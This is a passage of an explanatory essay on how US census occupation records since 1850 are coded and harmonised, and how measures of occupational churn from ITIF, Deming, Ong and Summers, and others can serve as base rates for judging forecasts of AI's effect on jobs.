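# Using Historical Rates of Occupational Change to Judge Forecasts of AI's Effect on Jobs

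## What the census records about occupations and how the records are made comparable

The United States census has recorded individuals' occupations since 1850, and economists use those records to measure how quickly the country's mix of work has changed. Some now apply the results to artificial intelligence (AI), which many people expect to transform employment within years. In 2017, Robert Atkinson and John Wu of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, quoted a Silicon Valley forecaster who thought technology would eliminate 80 to 90 percent of US jobs in 10 to 15 years. They answered such forecasts with 165 years of census data in *False Alarmism*. Three Harvard researchers, Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), used the same kind of evidence in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* to ask whether AI might disrupt work on the scale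 of steam power or electricity. They found that farming's share of American workers fell from more than 40 percent in 1880 to about 3 percent in 1970, or about 4 percentage points per decade.

Both studies reason from a base rate, meaning how often, or how fast, something has happened in comparable past cases. If a builder promises a new kitchen in three weeks but the firm's last twenty took between seven and twelve, a sensible customer starts from an estimate of about nine weeks and moves toward three only for a specific reason, such as a smaller room or a bigger crew. This comparison works only if someone recorded the start and finish dates of the past jobs in a consistent way. The US census has not recorded occupations consistently, so much of the work in this field goes into making one census comparable with the next.

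### Jobs, occupations and tasks

A job is one position at one employer. An occupation is a category, such as bookkeeper, that a statistical agency uses to group people who do similar work. A task is a single activity within a job, such as reconciling a bank statement.

Comparisons between censuses show only the movement of workers across occupations. If every bookkeeper switched from ledgers to spreadsheets but the number of bookkeepers stayed the same, the figures would show no change. Meyer and Osborne (2005), in *Proposed Category System for 1960-2000 Census Occupations*, give the example of nurses, whose duties have been greatly altered by technology while the category "nurses" has kept a consistent definition. These data would likewise not show any effect of AI that stays within occupations.

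Occupational change also differs from turnover, the ongoing hires, quits and layoffs in a labor market. When one restaurant closes and another opens, some cooks lose jobs and others gain them, but cooks' employment share (the percentage of all employed people who work in that occupation) barely changes. Turnover is far larger than occupational change. ITIF reports that jobs lost to closures, contractions and layoffs equaled 5.7 percent of total employment per quarter in 2015, down from about 7.5 percent in the late 1990s. Its measure of occupational change for all of 2010 to 2015 was between 6 and 10 percent, depending on the classification. The two figures count different things, but they show that many workers can lose jobs while the mix of occupations changes little.

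### From a written answer to a code

The census asks people to describe their work in a few words. In 1900 Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle"; in 1910 both answered "Inventor, aeroplane." Before anyone can count such answers, a coder has to match each one to a title in the Census Bureau's Alphabetical Index of Occupations and Industries, which assigns every title to a numbered occupation.

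*1940 Occupation, Industry, and Class of Worker Coding and Verification* (Jenkens, 1983) describes how clerks coded answers about work in the 1940 census. Alba Edwards, the Census Bureau's occupation specialist, prepared an index that sorted more than 25,000 designations into 451 occupations and occupation groups. Clerks looked up each answer in the index and wrote down five digits, three for the occupation and two for the industry. They took answers the index did not cover to a supervisor. Other clerks rechecked a sample of each coder's work, and the size of the sample depended on the coder's past error rate.

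Clerks still match job titles to occupation codes, although software has done part of the matching since 2012. The Census Bureau's *Changes to the Alphabetical Index of Occupations* reports that the index now covers more than 32,000 titles, which are matched to 570 codes. At every date, there are far more titles than codes. For example, "Technician, fingernail" entered the index in 2000 and belongs to a code called "Miscellaneous personal appearance workers." Published census data show only the code.

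The index is itself a historical source. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compares successive editions from 1930 to 2018, each with roughly 30,000 occupation titles, to find "new work", meaning titles that appear for the first time in a given decade. When coders keep meeting an answer they cannot place, managers decide whether the work is distinct and common enough to add as a title. The date of entry therefore marks when a specialty became common, which can be long after somebody first practiced it. "Airplane designer" was added in 1950, four decades after the Wrights' answer. "Artificial intelligence specialist" was added in 2000 and "Sommelier" in 2010. To check the timing, Autor and colleagues searched digitized English-language books and found that the median new title enters the index in about the decade before or during its peak use in print.

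The Bureau does not systematically delete titles from the index when they fall out of use, because they may occasionally come up again. Researchers can therefore use the index to date the arrival of a kind of work but not its disappearance. The Bureau also does not publish how many people hold each title, so researchers have to estimate how many Americans work in new titles from the share of new titles within each code.

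### Classifications that keep changing

The Bureau groups job titles under occupation codes, which it has reorganized in almost every census since 1850. Meyer and Osborne count 287 occupations in the 1950 list, 441 in 1970 and 504 in 1980. Some revisions did much more than add detail. IPUMS, the University of Minnesota project that most researchers use for historical census data, describes the reorganizations of 1910, 1940, 1980 and 2000 as dramatic. Nineteenth-century lists sorted people largely by where they worked, so a code might show that a man worked for a railroad but not what he did there. Edwards's 1940 scheme sorted people by function and moved the workplace into a separate industry code. Other revisions were mild. Williams and Flood (2020), in *Harmonizing the 2010 and 2002 Census Occupation Coding Schemes*, found that 427 of the 539 codes in the 2010 list had the same number and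 label as in 2002.

To compare two censuses, researchers need a crosswalk, a table that maps the occupation codes of one census to those of the other. For censuses after 1950, the Bureau builds crosswalks by double coding, which means coding a sample of people under both the old list and the new. After the 1970 census, for example, the Bureau found that 60 percent of the people under the new code "Archivists and curators" would have counted as "Miscellaneous social scientists" in 1960, and 40 percent as professional workers "not elsewhere classified" (n.e.c.).

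IPUMS uses these percentages to assign everyone in a code to the category that the largest group of them would have fallen into. It therefore treats every archivist and curator of 1970 as a miscellaneous social scientist, and it repeats the step census by census until it reaches the target list. Often the rule misclassifies few people. When Williams and Flood traced the 2010 code for human resources workers back to 2002, they estimated that 741,597 of its members came from the old human resources code and 301 from supervisors of farming, fishing and forestry workers. In other cases it misclassifies many. About 65 percent of the "Gaming managers" of 2000 would have counted in 1990 as managers of food-serving and lodging establishments, so IPUMS assigns all of them to that category. For one large group of shop staff in 1970, the most common category in the 1980 list was selling motor vehicles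 and boats, with 37 percent. Meyer and Osborne put the whole group into a residual sales category rather than relabel the other 63 percent as car dealers.

The choice of target list matters as well. IPUMS offers three:

- **The 1950 basis (OCC1950)** covers every available census from 1850 on. For most censuses before 1940 no crosswalk was necessary, because staff coded people's original wording straight into the 1950 categories.
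- **The 1990 basis (OCC1990)** starts in 1950 and has 389 categories, which Meyer and Osborne designed at the Bureau of Labor Statistics. IPUMS picked 1990 so that no census would have to cross both of the big breaks, 1970 to 1980 and 1990 to 2000.
- **The 2010 basis (OCC2010)** also starts in 1950.

Atkinson and Wu ran their analysis twice, using the 1950 occupational categories for 1850 to 2015 and the 2010 categories for 1950 to 2015. The second run is useful because, according to IPUMS's *OCC1950* documentation, translation into the 1950 categories is "particularly problematic for 1980 onward," the period that matters most for computers and AI.

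Deming and colleagues instead join three crosswalks end to end. They use the 1950 basis for 1880 to 1950 and occ1990dd for 1950 to 2000. This variant of the 1990 basis, which the economists David Autor and David Dorn used in a 2013 study of service jobs, merges some of its categories further so that the same occupations exist in every census from 1980 on. For 2000 to 2022, Deming and colleagues use their own crosswalk, built on the Standard Occupational Classification, the federal scheme behind the Bureau's lists since 1980. The crosswalks meet at 1950 and 2000, years for which the same workers have codes under both neighboring schemes, so the researchers can match the two sets of categories on a single population.

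They then combine all the occupations into 20 broad groups, such as sales or transportation. Broad groups limit the effect of coding errors, since confusing two kinds of clerk doesn't change the totals if both belong to the same group. However, they also hide real shifts from one kind of clerk to the other.

### Computer programmers under four lists

Programmers show what these procedures do to an occupation that technology created. The table follows them through Meyer and Osborne's mappings.

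| Census | Code in that census's own list | On the 1990 basis | On the 1950 basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | No separate code | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| 1970 | 003 | 229, computer software developers | Professional workers, n.e.c. |
| 1980 and 1990 | 229 | 229 | Professional workers, n.e.c. |
| 2000 | 101 and 102 | 229 | Professional workers, n.e.c. |

About 95 percent of the people classified as programmers in 1970 kept that title under the 1980 list, and the rest were reclassified as systems analysts. A researcher using the 1990 basis can therefore follow programmers from 1970 onward. Their numbers seem to jump from zero in 1970 because the 1960 list had no category for them, though people already wrote programs for a living.

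Using the fixed 1950 list of occupations makes long comparisons possible but loses detail at both ends of the record. The list has no separate category for programmers, so they are counted in the residual professional category with systems analysts, urban planners, vocational counselors and radio announcers. Growth in programming enlarges that category, but a fall in the number of announcers would offset part of the growth, and the total would not show either change separately. Similarly, workers in any 1850 occupation that had no equivalent in 1950 were placed in a broader category.

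IPUMS's *Occupation and Industry Variables* states that "a complete reconciliation of these coding schemes is impossible." Meyer and Osborne tried to find out how serious the resulting errors are. They looked for occupations whose average earnings, spread of earnings or share of the workforce jumped between one census and the next, reasoning that a sharp jump probably reflects a changed definition. The 1950 and 1990 schemes performed about equally well. This gives some reassurance about gross errors, but the test assumes that real occupations change gradually, so it cannot help much in deciding whether a sudden change is genuine.

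### Missing years and false zeros

The most obvious gap is 1890. A fire in 1921 ruined most of that census's original schedules, and the series that Deming and colleagues use skips from 1880 to 1900. They acknowledge that comparing this twenty-year interval with ordinary decades may overstate the pace of change at the time.

Smaller gaps are harder to spot. Atkinson and Wu found occupations with workers in one census, none in the next, and workers again in the one after. Some zeros are real, and they left those alone. For example, it makes sense that the data contain no aeronautical engineers in 1910 and 401 in 1920. But the data also show 3,765 college presidents and deans in 1930, none in 1940 and 5,728 in 1950. The 1940 zero is probably due to how occupations were coded. IPUMS's *1940 Occupation Codes* has a single code for "College presidents, professors, and instructors," so presidents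 can't be counted separately. (The same list puts bookkeepers, accountants and cashiers under one code.) Atkinson and Wu filled the gap with the midpoint of the 1930 and 1950 figures, about 4,750.

Atkinson and Wu needed a different correction where an occupation vanished and no later figure existed to interpolate from. The number of decorators and window dressers had grown for at least 70 years up to 1960, then dropped to zero in 1970. Meyer and Osborne's tables list a 1970 census code for window dressers, which supports the view that the workers were lost in recoding. Atkinson and Wu entered zero for both 1960 and 1970, which removes the occupation from that decade's comparison.

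Both repairs are reasonable, and both lower the measured amount of change. Without them, a false zero would count as the loss of an entire occupation and, in the presidents' case, its return ten years later. The repairs also require researchers to judge which disappearances are real. If they mistook an occupation's real collapse within a decade for a coding problem, their method would remove from the data the kind of event that AI forecasters have in mind.

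Recent data contain errors like these too. During 2020 the Bureau edited its index, moving certain job titles from the code for supervisors of personal care and service workers to a code for personal service managers. The estimate for supervisors then fell and the estimate for managers rose. The pandemic was hurting service work at the same time, so analysts at first had a plausible economic explanation for the decline. They traced part of it to the index only because the decline was larger than they expected and the estimate for managers had risen.

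### People the census left out or miscounted

In 1850 the occupation question applied only to free males aged 15 and over. The 1860 census extended it to free women. Neither census recorded occupations for enslaved people, who numbered nearly four million by 1860 and did much of the South's farm work. The question first covered everyone in 1870.

Changes in who was counted badly distort the earliest comparisons. ITIF reports that the number of farm laborers grew by 186 percent during the 1860s, after adjusting for growth in total employment, and attributes part of the shift in farming to emancipation. Emancipation did transform the terms on which people worked, but a freedman who picked cotton for wages in 1870 appears in the data as an additional farm laborer even if he had picked cotton in the same field in 1860, when he was enslaved and not counted. An unknown part of the increase therefore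 reflects the counting of people who had previously been left out. Changes measured over the 1850s may be distorted in the same way by the counting of women. The series that Deming and colleagues built avoids both problems because it starts in 1880.

The census continued to record women's work poorly long after that. Until 1930 it gave an occupation to anyone "gainfully employed" over the previous year, a vague standard that IPUMS considers especially troublesome for women, children and seasonal workers. In 1940 the Bureau adopted the modern labor force concept and asked whether people had worked during a particular week. Both the question and the classification therefore changed between 1930 and 1940. The minimum age also rose, from 10 in 1880 to 14 in 1940 and 16 in 1980, though Deming and colleagues avoid most of this problem by including only workers aged 18 to 64.

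Farm families raised the most difficult cases, because a farmer's wife and children often worked the land without pay. Under the 1940 rules, if a woman of any age or a child under 18 lived with family on a farm and reported farm labor without saying whether it was paid, the clerk entered "unpaid family worker." The clerk recorded a man in the same position as a wage worker. IPUMS applies its own rules to earlier years. In the data for 1850 to 1880, it counts a laborer with no stated industry as a farm laborer if a farmer lived in the household. For 1860 to 1900, it treats a woman who answered "housekeeper" as having no occupation if she was related to the head of the household. Agriculture accounts for much of the occupational change in the early record, so rules of this kind affect a substantial number of workers.

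Clerks in 1940 also had a list of "peculiar occupations for women," among them auctioneer, butcher, electrician, machinist and plumber. When a woman reported one of these, the clerk checked the schedule to see whether the enumerator had recorded her occupation or sex incorrectly. This presumably caught some real errors, but because clerks did not do the same check for women who reported typical jobs such as typing, it could only push the data toward undercounting women in unusual trades.

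### Surveys between the censuses

Because the census is taken every ten years, it can miss a lot of occupational change. ITIF notes that an occupation might shrink in the middle of a decade and recover by the end, which would disrupt its workers but not show up in a comparison between censuses. Two surveys provide data for the years in between.

The American Community Survey, the larger of the two surveys, collects occupations from nearly 2.5 million people every year, according to the Census Bureau's *Using an Autocoder to Code Industry & Occupation in the American Community Survey*. Both long-run studies use it for their figures after 2000. The Current Population Survey is monthly and has used the census occupation codes since 1968. Its samples are much smaller, so Deming and colleagues average the months of each year to steady the results. Its data are also more recent. Their 2024 study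 could use the monthly survey through April of that year, while their figures from the larger survey stopped at 2022.

The American Community Survey adopted the 2010 code list in 2010 and the monthly Current Population Survey adopted it in 2011, so an annual series from either can jump in a year when nothing unusual happened to jobs. For part of their analysis, Deming and colleagues preferred the census and the American Community Survey to the Current Population Survey because the occupation codes were more consistent over time. The Current Population Survey also has a gap in a period that matters for tracking AI's effects. The federal government shutdown prevented any collection in October 2025, according to IPUMS's *OCC1950* page for the survey.

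## Calculating churn and reading the American record since 1850

Once two censuses share a list of occupations, researchers still have to reduce hundreds of differences between them to one number. Studies of the American record use different formulas to do this. In the invented example below, the same decade of change scores 20, 40 or 56 percent depending on the formula.

### Adding up changes in employment share

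Deming and colleagues use occupational churn. For each occupation, they subtract its employment share at the start of a decade from its share at the end and ignore the sign of the result. They then add up the results for all occupations:

C = Σ |s₁ − s₀|

Here s₀ and s₁ are an occupation's shares of employment at the start and end of the period, and Σ means the sum over all occupations. For example, sales occupations fell from 10.8 percent in 2012 to 9.1 percent in 2022, while business occupations rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent. These changes add 1.7 and 1.4 percentage points to churn.

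Shares always total 100 percent, so when one occupation loses a point of share, others gain a point between them, and churn counts both the loss and the gain. Halving churn removes the double count and gives the dissimilarity index, D = C ÷ 2. This index is the smallest percentage of workers who would have to change occupation to turn one job mix into the other. A third long-run study, the Cleveland Fed's *Changes in the Occupational Structure of the United States*, uses it for 1860 to 2015.

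Suppose an economy has four occupations and grows from 1,000 workers to 1,400 in a decade.

| Occupation | Workers at start | Workers at end | Share at start | Share at end | Change in share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 500 | 560 | 50% | 40% | −10 |
| Weavers | 200 | 140 | 20% | 10% | −10 |
| Clerks | 100 | 308 | 10% | 22% | +12 |
| Teachers | 200 | 392 | 20% | 28% | +8 |

Churn is 10 + 10 + 12 + 8 = 40 percentage points, and the dissimilarity index is 20 percent. At least 280 of the 1,400 workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

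Neither number measures how many people changed occupation. The number of farmers rose by 60 over the decade, so farming could have lost a fifth of its share without any farmer leaving farming, as long as most new workers became clerks or teachers. If a weaver and a clerk swap jobs, churn is zero even though two people have changed occupation.

### Allowing for a growing workforce

Atkinson and Wu start from numbers of jobs. Their method one compares the size of each occupation at the end of a decade with the size it would have reached by growing at the same rate as total employment. If an occupation grew 4 percent while all jobs grew 10 percent, it counts as a 6 percent decline. They add up these gaps, ignoring signs, and divide by the number of jobs at the start of the decade:

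M₁ = Σ |n₁ − G × n₀| ÷ N₀

In this formula, n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of workers in an occupation at the start and end, N₀ is total employment at the start, and G is the growth factor of total employment, which is 1.4 in the example. At the average growth rate, the number of farmers would have risen from 500 to 700, but it rose only to 560, a shortfall of 140. Weavers also fell short by 140, while clerks exceeded the number expected at that rate by 168 and teachers by 112. The four gaps total 560, or 56 percent of the original 1,000 workers.

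That is exactly 1.4 times the churn of 40. Neither study gives this conversion, but it follows from their definitions. The number of workers in an occupation equals its share times total employment, so n₀ = s₀ × N₀ and n₁ = s₁ × G × N₀. The gap n₁ − G × n₀ is therefore G × N₀ × (s₁ − s₀). Adding up the gaps without their signs and dividing by N₀ leaves

M₁ = G × C

Method one therefore gives different scores to two decades with identical shifts in the job mix if the workforce grew faster in one of them. This mostly affects the early record. ITIF reports that the labor force grew by more than 40 percent in every decade of the 1800s, so its figures for those decades are at least 1.4 times the churn. Its figure for the 1850s, 60 percent, corresponds to churn of at most 43 points.

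Atkinson and Wu's method two counts growing occupations in the same way but includes a declining occupation only if it lost jobs outright. The method therefore excludes the farmers in the example, whose numbers rose. The description leaves unclear whether a shrinking occupation counts for the jobs it actually lost (60 for the weavers) or for its whole shortfall (140). Method two gives 34 percent on the first reading and 42 percent on the second.

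On either reading, method two includes half of method one's total, because the surpluses of fast-growing occupations always equal the shortfalls of the others. This explains why switching to method two halves ITIF's figures, from 60 to 30 percent for the 1850s and from 22 to 11 percent for 1880 to 1900. Almost no occupation shrank outright while the workforce was growing so fast, so method two counted little besides the surpluses. The overlap also means that the high correlation between the two methods, 0.92 with the 1950 categories, is weaker support for either one than Atkinson and Wu suggest.

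The Economic Policy Institute's chart *Change in occupational employment shares, by decade, 1940–2015* provides a check on the conversion. It reworks Atkinson and Wu's data into changes in share, giving 9.2 percent for the 1980s, 9.3 for the 1990s and 6.3 for the 2000s. These look like dissimilarity indexes, and doubling them gives 18.4, 18.6 and 12.6 points of churn. The results are a little below ITIF's method-one figures of about 20, 20 and 14 percent, as the formula predicts for decades of modest employment growth.

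### Atkinson and Wu's results, 1850 to 2015

ITIF finds that churn, calculated by method one with the 1950 categories, peaked at over 50 percent in the two decades from 1850 to 1870. It was above 25 percent in every decade from 1920 to 1980 and around 20 percent in the 1980s and 1990s, then fell to 14 percent in the 2000s and 6 percent in 2010 to 2015. The 2010 categories give higher figures of 46 percent in the 1960s, 18 percent in the 2000s and 10 percent in 2010 to 2015.

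Atkinson and Wu conclude that occupational change is at a historic low, with churn over the last 20 years at 38 percent of its level from 1950 to 2000. Churn did fall, but their figure probably overstates the drop. Jobs grew less than a third as fast after 2000 as in the 1950s and 1960s, and slower growth lowers the churn measured by method one even if the job mix shifts just as much. The final period also covers only five years. In the Economic Policy Institute's figures, which remove the effect of workforce growth, change in the 2000s was 56 percent of the 1950 to 2000 average.

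ITIF also reports outright losses, meaning the jobs lost in occupations that shrank over a decade, as a share of all jobs. These are closer to what people fear from automation. They were very low from 1850 to 1880, when even occupations of declining importance kept adding workers. They peaked at almost 9 percent in the 1940s, when the country lost 557,071 farm laborers, about 452,000 private household workers and 18,376 telegraph operators. Losses averaged 5.9 percent per decade in the twentieth century. They were 4.1 percent from 2000 to 2010 and 1.8 percent over the following five years.

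The 1850s had the most churn in ITIF's record but few outright losses, while the 1940s had less churn but the most outright losses. A forecast that AI will eliminate jobs is therefore easier to compare with the series on outright losses than with the headline churn rate, which also counts occupations that grew slowly.

### How many of the changes came from technology

Technology is only one cause of churn. The number of child-care workers nearly doubled between 1990 and 2010, which Atkinson and Wu attribute partly to changing attitudes toward both parents working. To isolate technology's effect, they judged whether an innovation had created or eliminated jobs in each occupation in each decade. They found no decade between 1850 and 2010 in which technology directly created as many jobs as it eliminated. With the 2010 categories, the 1950s came closest, with 83 jobs created for every 100 eliminated.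 The ratio for 2010 to 2015 was the second highest, at about 60 per 100.

They call these assessments "a judgement call." They credited technology with the 7,000 car-repair jobs created in the 1910s, but attributed the mid-century growth of car repair to rising living standards and the spread of suburbs. They counted the decline of household servants as technological, because vacuum cleaners and washing machines let families do the work themselves. They did not count a fall in avionics technicians in the 1980s as technological. For manufacturing, they assumed that trade caused a quarter of the job losses in the 1980s and half of those in the 2000s. This assumption moved the ratio for the 2000s only from 32 to 33 percent.

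The car-repair rule matters more, because it treats gains and losses differently. Jobs count as lost to technology when machinery lets farmers grow the same crop with fewer workers, but the new jobs don't count as technological when that productivity gain makes people richer and they spend the money on cars and repairs. Atkinson and Wu argue that most new jobs arise in this indirect way. They calculate that janitors, freight and stock movers, maids and secretaries accounted for 56 percent of net job creation in the 1960s, and no new invention defined any of those occupations. Their finding about direct effects therefore depends a good deal on where they drew the line between direct and indirect. It is not evidence that technology reduced total employment, which grew throughout the period.

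### Deming, Ong and Summers's results, 1880 to 2024

Deming and colleagues calculate churn from their 20 broad groups. Deming explains in *To predict the future of work with AI, study the past*, a post in his newsletter Forked Lightning, that the labor market has changed too much since 1880 for detailed occupations to be comparable. The figures come from census samples that contain between 1 and 10 percent of the population.

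Some grouping decisions affect the results. The modern federal classification counts people who run farms as managers, so following it would have made part of the decline of farming look like a decline in management. Deming, Ong and Summers moved farm owners into the farming group and, where they could, moved supervisors out of management and into the groups they supervise, according to their *Data Appendix* (2024). To calculate the long-run shares of groups such as farming and blue-collar work, they translated every census into the 1950 categories. For churn they used their chain of three crosswalks, which classifies people more accurately but makes the shares less stable over time, so some of the measured churn may come from linking the classifications.

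They rank the periods as follows:

- **1880 to 1900** was more disruptive than any decade of the computer era, though this interval covers twenty years.
- **1940 to 1970** was the most volatile stretch in the whole record.
- **1990 to 2017** was the calmest. The 1990s and 2010s were among the least volatile decades since 1880, and the 2000s were not far behind.

The study shows churn in bar charts and prints no table of values. In the version reissued as *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025), the last chart's scale ends at 22.5 percentage points, so every decade's churn was below that. Figures in the text also imply a rough lower limit for the peak years. Between 1940 and 1970, farming's share fell by more than 13 points and that of transportation occupations by about 7. Other groups must have gained at least as much as these two lost, so churn over the three decades was at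 least 40 points, or about 13 per decade. Average churn at the peak was therefore between about 13 and 22.5 points per decade.

Measured churn for the most recent period depends heavily on the last year included. Churn from 2010 to 2019 was lower than in almost every earlier decade. When Deming and colleagues extended the window to 2022, churn was higher than in any period since the 1970s, and with monthly survey data through early 2024 it was slightly higher still. A longer window gives change more time to accumulate, but three extra years could not have moved the 2010s from near the bottom of the ranking to near the top unless the job mix had shifted unusually fast.

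The result surprised the researchers, who had expected to report that "Things aren't changing all that much," Deming says in the Harvard Gazette's *Is AI already shaking up labor market?* (2025). The new period also includes the pandemic, which closed restaurants and shops and moved office work into homes. The study does not determine whether the jump was a temporary response to COVID-19 or an early sign of disruption by AI.

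### What moved in each era

The decline of farming, from 41 percent of workers in 1880 to less than 2 percent today, is the largest shift in the record. Deming and colleagues report that farming's share fell by about 4 points per decade between 1880 and 1970. Other occupations had to gain the share that farming lost, so this decline alone produced at least 8 points of churn per decade. The Cleveland Fed's index implies churn of only 8.6 points for the entire economy between 2005 and 2015.

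The decline was steady because farmers adopted machines slowly. Inventors had built steam-powered machines by the early 1800s, but farmers didn't begin threshing grain with steam traction engines until the 1860s. These engines raised threshing productivity more than a hundredfold, according to Deming and colleagues, yet they took another half-century to spread. Gasoline tractors completed the process from the late 1910s on. Mechanical harvesting of cotton and other crops came after the Second World War, when many southern farmworkers moved north.

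At first, farming declined only as a share of the workforce. ITIF finds that farm employment grew by 14 percent between 1880 and 1900, while the rest of the workforce grew faster. The number of farmworkers did not begin to fall until after 1900. Farm occupations accounted for a third of all churn in the first decade of the twentieth century but less than 3 percent since the 1970s, which is one reason churn is lower today.

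**Blue-collar work, after 1960.** This group includes construction, manufacturing, transportation, repair and manual labor. Deming and colleagues find that its share of employment stayed near 40 percent from 1880 to 1960, fell ten points by 1980 and reached 20 percent by 2010. (Their introduction puts the 1960 share at nearly half, which does not fit the rest of the study.) The mix of occupations within the group changed considerably even while its total share was stable. Between 1940 and 1970, transportation occupations shrank from 15 to 8 percent of employment as cars and trucks replaced railroads, while construction, installation and repair grew.

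The later decline coincided with fast productivity growth in manufacturing, where output per hour rose faster than in the rest of the economy from 1970 to the early 2000s. Deming and colleagues point to computer-controlled machine tools, which a worker could program to cut a valve precisely. Over the same decades, managerial, technical and other professional jobs grew enough to offset the blue-collar loss, both in number and as a share of employment. Professional occupations made up less than 10 percent of employment in 1880 and about 45 percent in 2024.

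Office work grew for most of the record. According to the Cleveland Fed, office administration rose from 0.5 percent of employment in 1860 to a peak in 1980. It was still 12.4 percent in 2015, after falling 1.2 points in ten years, its largest decline in any ten-year period. Some kinds of office work shrank much more than others. Deming and colleagues find that secretaries, administrative assistants, typists and proofreaders fell from 5.8 percent of all jobs in 1990 to 2.2 percent in 2024, while financial, billing and information-processing clerks fell from 2 to 1.1 percent.

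Summers's explanation, in the Harvard Gazette, is that few people once used keyboards, and many of them typed all day. Now nearly everyone types, and fewer people do it as their whole job. Some of the change also comes from new job titles. The number of managers grew by four million between 2013 and 2023, and Deming and colleagues acknowledge that some of them would once have been called office supervisors.

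Secretaries lost more than 60 percent of their share of employment in 34 years, but this added relatively little to total churn because the group was never very large. Its share fell by about 1.1 points per decade, roughly a quarter of the pace of farming. An occupation can therefore largely disappear without making total churn unusually high in any decade.

Retail sales jobs, which here include cashiers, rental clerks and first-line supervisors, held steady at about 7.5 percent of employment from 2003 to 2013, then fell to 5.7 percent by 2023. Deming and colleagues report that the United States had 850,000 fewer of these workers in 2023 than in 2013, although total employment had grown by more than 19 million. Online shopping's share of retail sales more than doubled after 2015, to 15.6 percent, and output per hour in retail grew by 4 to 5 percent a year, compared with an average of 2 percent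 across the economy.

They regard this as suggestive evidence of an early effect of AI, since online retailers were using predictive models to recommend products, set prices and stock warehouses by the mid-2010s. The evidence is indirect because it shows that online shopping displaced shop work, but not how much of online shopping's growth was due to AI rather than to cheap delivery, smartphones or, after 2020, the pandemic. Online retail also created jobs. The number of stockers and order fillers rose from 1.8 million to more than 2.8 million, which exceeds the number of retail sales jobs lost, and the number of light-truck delivery drivers rose by 29 percent. The figures do not show whether former cashiers took those jobs.

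### When change was fastest

In all the studies, occupational change slowed in the last decades of the twentieth century, but the date of its peak varies. ITIF puts the peak in 1850 to 1870 with one set of categories and in the 1960s with the other. Deming and colleagues put it in 1940 to 1970. The Cleveland Fed's dissimilarity index was highest for the 1940s, at 10.7 percent, followed by the 1900s, at 9.9 percent. It averaged 6.8 percent over 14 decades, which corresponds to churn of 13.6 points.

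Deming and colleagues start in 1880, so their results do not conflict with a peak before then. The Cleveland Fed's results do conflict with one, because its data begin in 1860 and show less change in the 1860s than in the 1940s. Its churn for the 1860s must have been below 21.4 points, which is twice the peak value of the index. ITIF's figure for the same decade is over 50 percent, and dividing it by 1.4 to remove the effect of workforce growth still gives about 36 percent.

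Much of this gap probably comes from how farm work is grouped. Atkinson and Wu count farm owners and tenants, who declined by 36 percent relative to total employment in the 1860s, separately from farm laborers, whose numbers rose sharply. The Cleveland Fed's data put both in a single farming group, so the two changes largely cancel out. The earliest peak is the least reliable because the jump in farm laborers partly reflects freed people's work being counted for the first time.

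ITIF's other peak, 46 percent in the 1960s, also looks doubtful. The Economic Policy Institute's series, which matches ITIF's results for the 1950 categories, implies churn of 23.6 points in that decade, the lowest of the four decades from 1940 to 1980. For employment growth alone to explain the difference, total employment would have had to nearly double during the 1960s. It grew far less, so the categories must account for most of the difference.

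Atkinson and Wu's list of declining occupations suggests how. Under the 2010 categories, the number of office clerks fell by 1.8 million during the 1960s, and the number of "other production workers" fell by 1.9 million. Yet Deming and colleagues find that clerical work was growing rapidly at the time, and ITIF itself lists secretaries and administrative assistants among the decade's fastest-growing occupations. The 1970 census list was much more detailed than earlier ones, so coders probably moved many people from general categories into specific ones, and this appeared in the data as occupational change.

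The 1940s are the strongest candidate for the peak of occupational churn. They rank first in the Cleveland Fed's index and in the Economic Policy Institute's series, had the highest rate of outright job losses, and fall within the period that Deming and colleagues identify as the most volatile. Their lead in the Economic Policy Institute's series is narrow, at 13.4 percent compared with 13.2 percent for the 1970s.

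The table below gives ITIF's figures as published and doubles those of the Economic Policy Institute and the Cleveland Fed to express them as churn. A dash means the study gives no usable figure for the period.

| Period | ITIF method one, 1950 categories (%) | ITIF method one, 2010 categories (%) | Churn from Economic Policy Institute (points) | Churn from Cleveland Fed (points) | Ranking by Deming and colleagues |
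|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1850s | 60 | – | – | – | – |
| 1860s | over 50 | – | – | below 21.4 | – |
| 1880–1900 | 22 | – | – | – | above any decade of the computer era |
| 1900s | – | – | – | 19.8 | – |
| 1920s and 1930s | above 25 | – | – | – | – |
| 1940s | above 25 | – | 26.8 | 21.4 | part of the peak |
| 1950s | above 25 | – | 25.8 | – | part of the peak |
| 1960s | above 25 | 46 | 23.6 | 16.0 | part of the peak |
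| 1970s | above 25 | – | 26.4 | – | calmer than 1940–1970 |
| 1980s | about 20 | – | 18.4 | – | – |
| 1990s | about 20 | – | 18.6 | – | among the calmest |
| 2000s | 14 | 18 | 12.6 | – | nearly as calm |
| 2010–2015 | 6 | 10 | 6.1 | 8.6 (2005–2015) | – |
| 2010–2019 | – | – | – | – | among the calmest |
| 2010–2022 | – | – | – | – | highest since the 1970s |

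## Counting the occupations that appear and disappear

Churn measures how far employment shares have moved, but many AI forecasts predict that whole occupations will vanish and new ones will replace them. Two findings about how often this has happened seem to conflict. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2016) traced the 271 detailed occupations of the 1950 census to 2010 and found that only one, elevator operator, disappeared largely because of automation. Autor and colleagues estimate that roughly 60 percent of the people employed in 2018 worked under job titles that the Census Bureau had added to its index since 1940.

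Bessen counts census codes that disappeared, while Autor and colleagues count job titles that appeared, and an average code covers about a hundred titles. Car repair shows how both findings can be true. In 1940 the code for automobile mechanics covered 84 titles. Its closest successor in 2018 covered 134, according to a 2021 draft by Autor and colleagues, including "Hybrid Car Mechanic," "Fuel Injection Servicer" and three kinds of air-conditioning specialist. Brake repair titles alone rose from four to nine. The occupation counts as a surviving code, even though about 50 of its 134 titles, or 37 percent, are new.

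### Complete and partial automation

Bessen defines automation as machines taking over one or more of an occupation's tasks or reducing the time people need for them. Automation is complete if no tasks remain for a person and partial if some do. Partial automation can increase employment.

The number of workers an industry needs equals the labor required for each unit times the number of units it sells. During the nineteenth century, machines took over 98 percent of the labor of weaving a yard of cloth. With one-fiftieth of the labor left in each yard, employment could still grow if people bought more than fifty times as much cloth. The number of weaving jobs did grow, because the price fell and sales rose by more than that. If machines had also taken over the last 2 percent, there would have been no weaving jobs left, however much cloth people bought.

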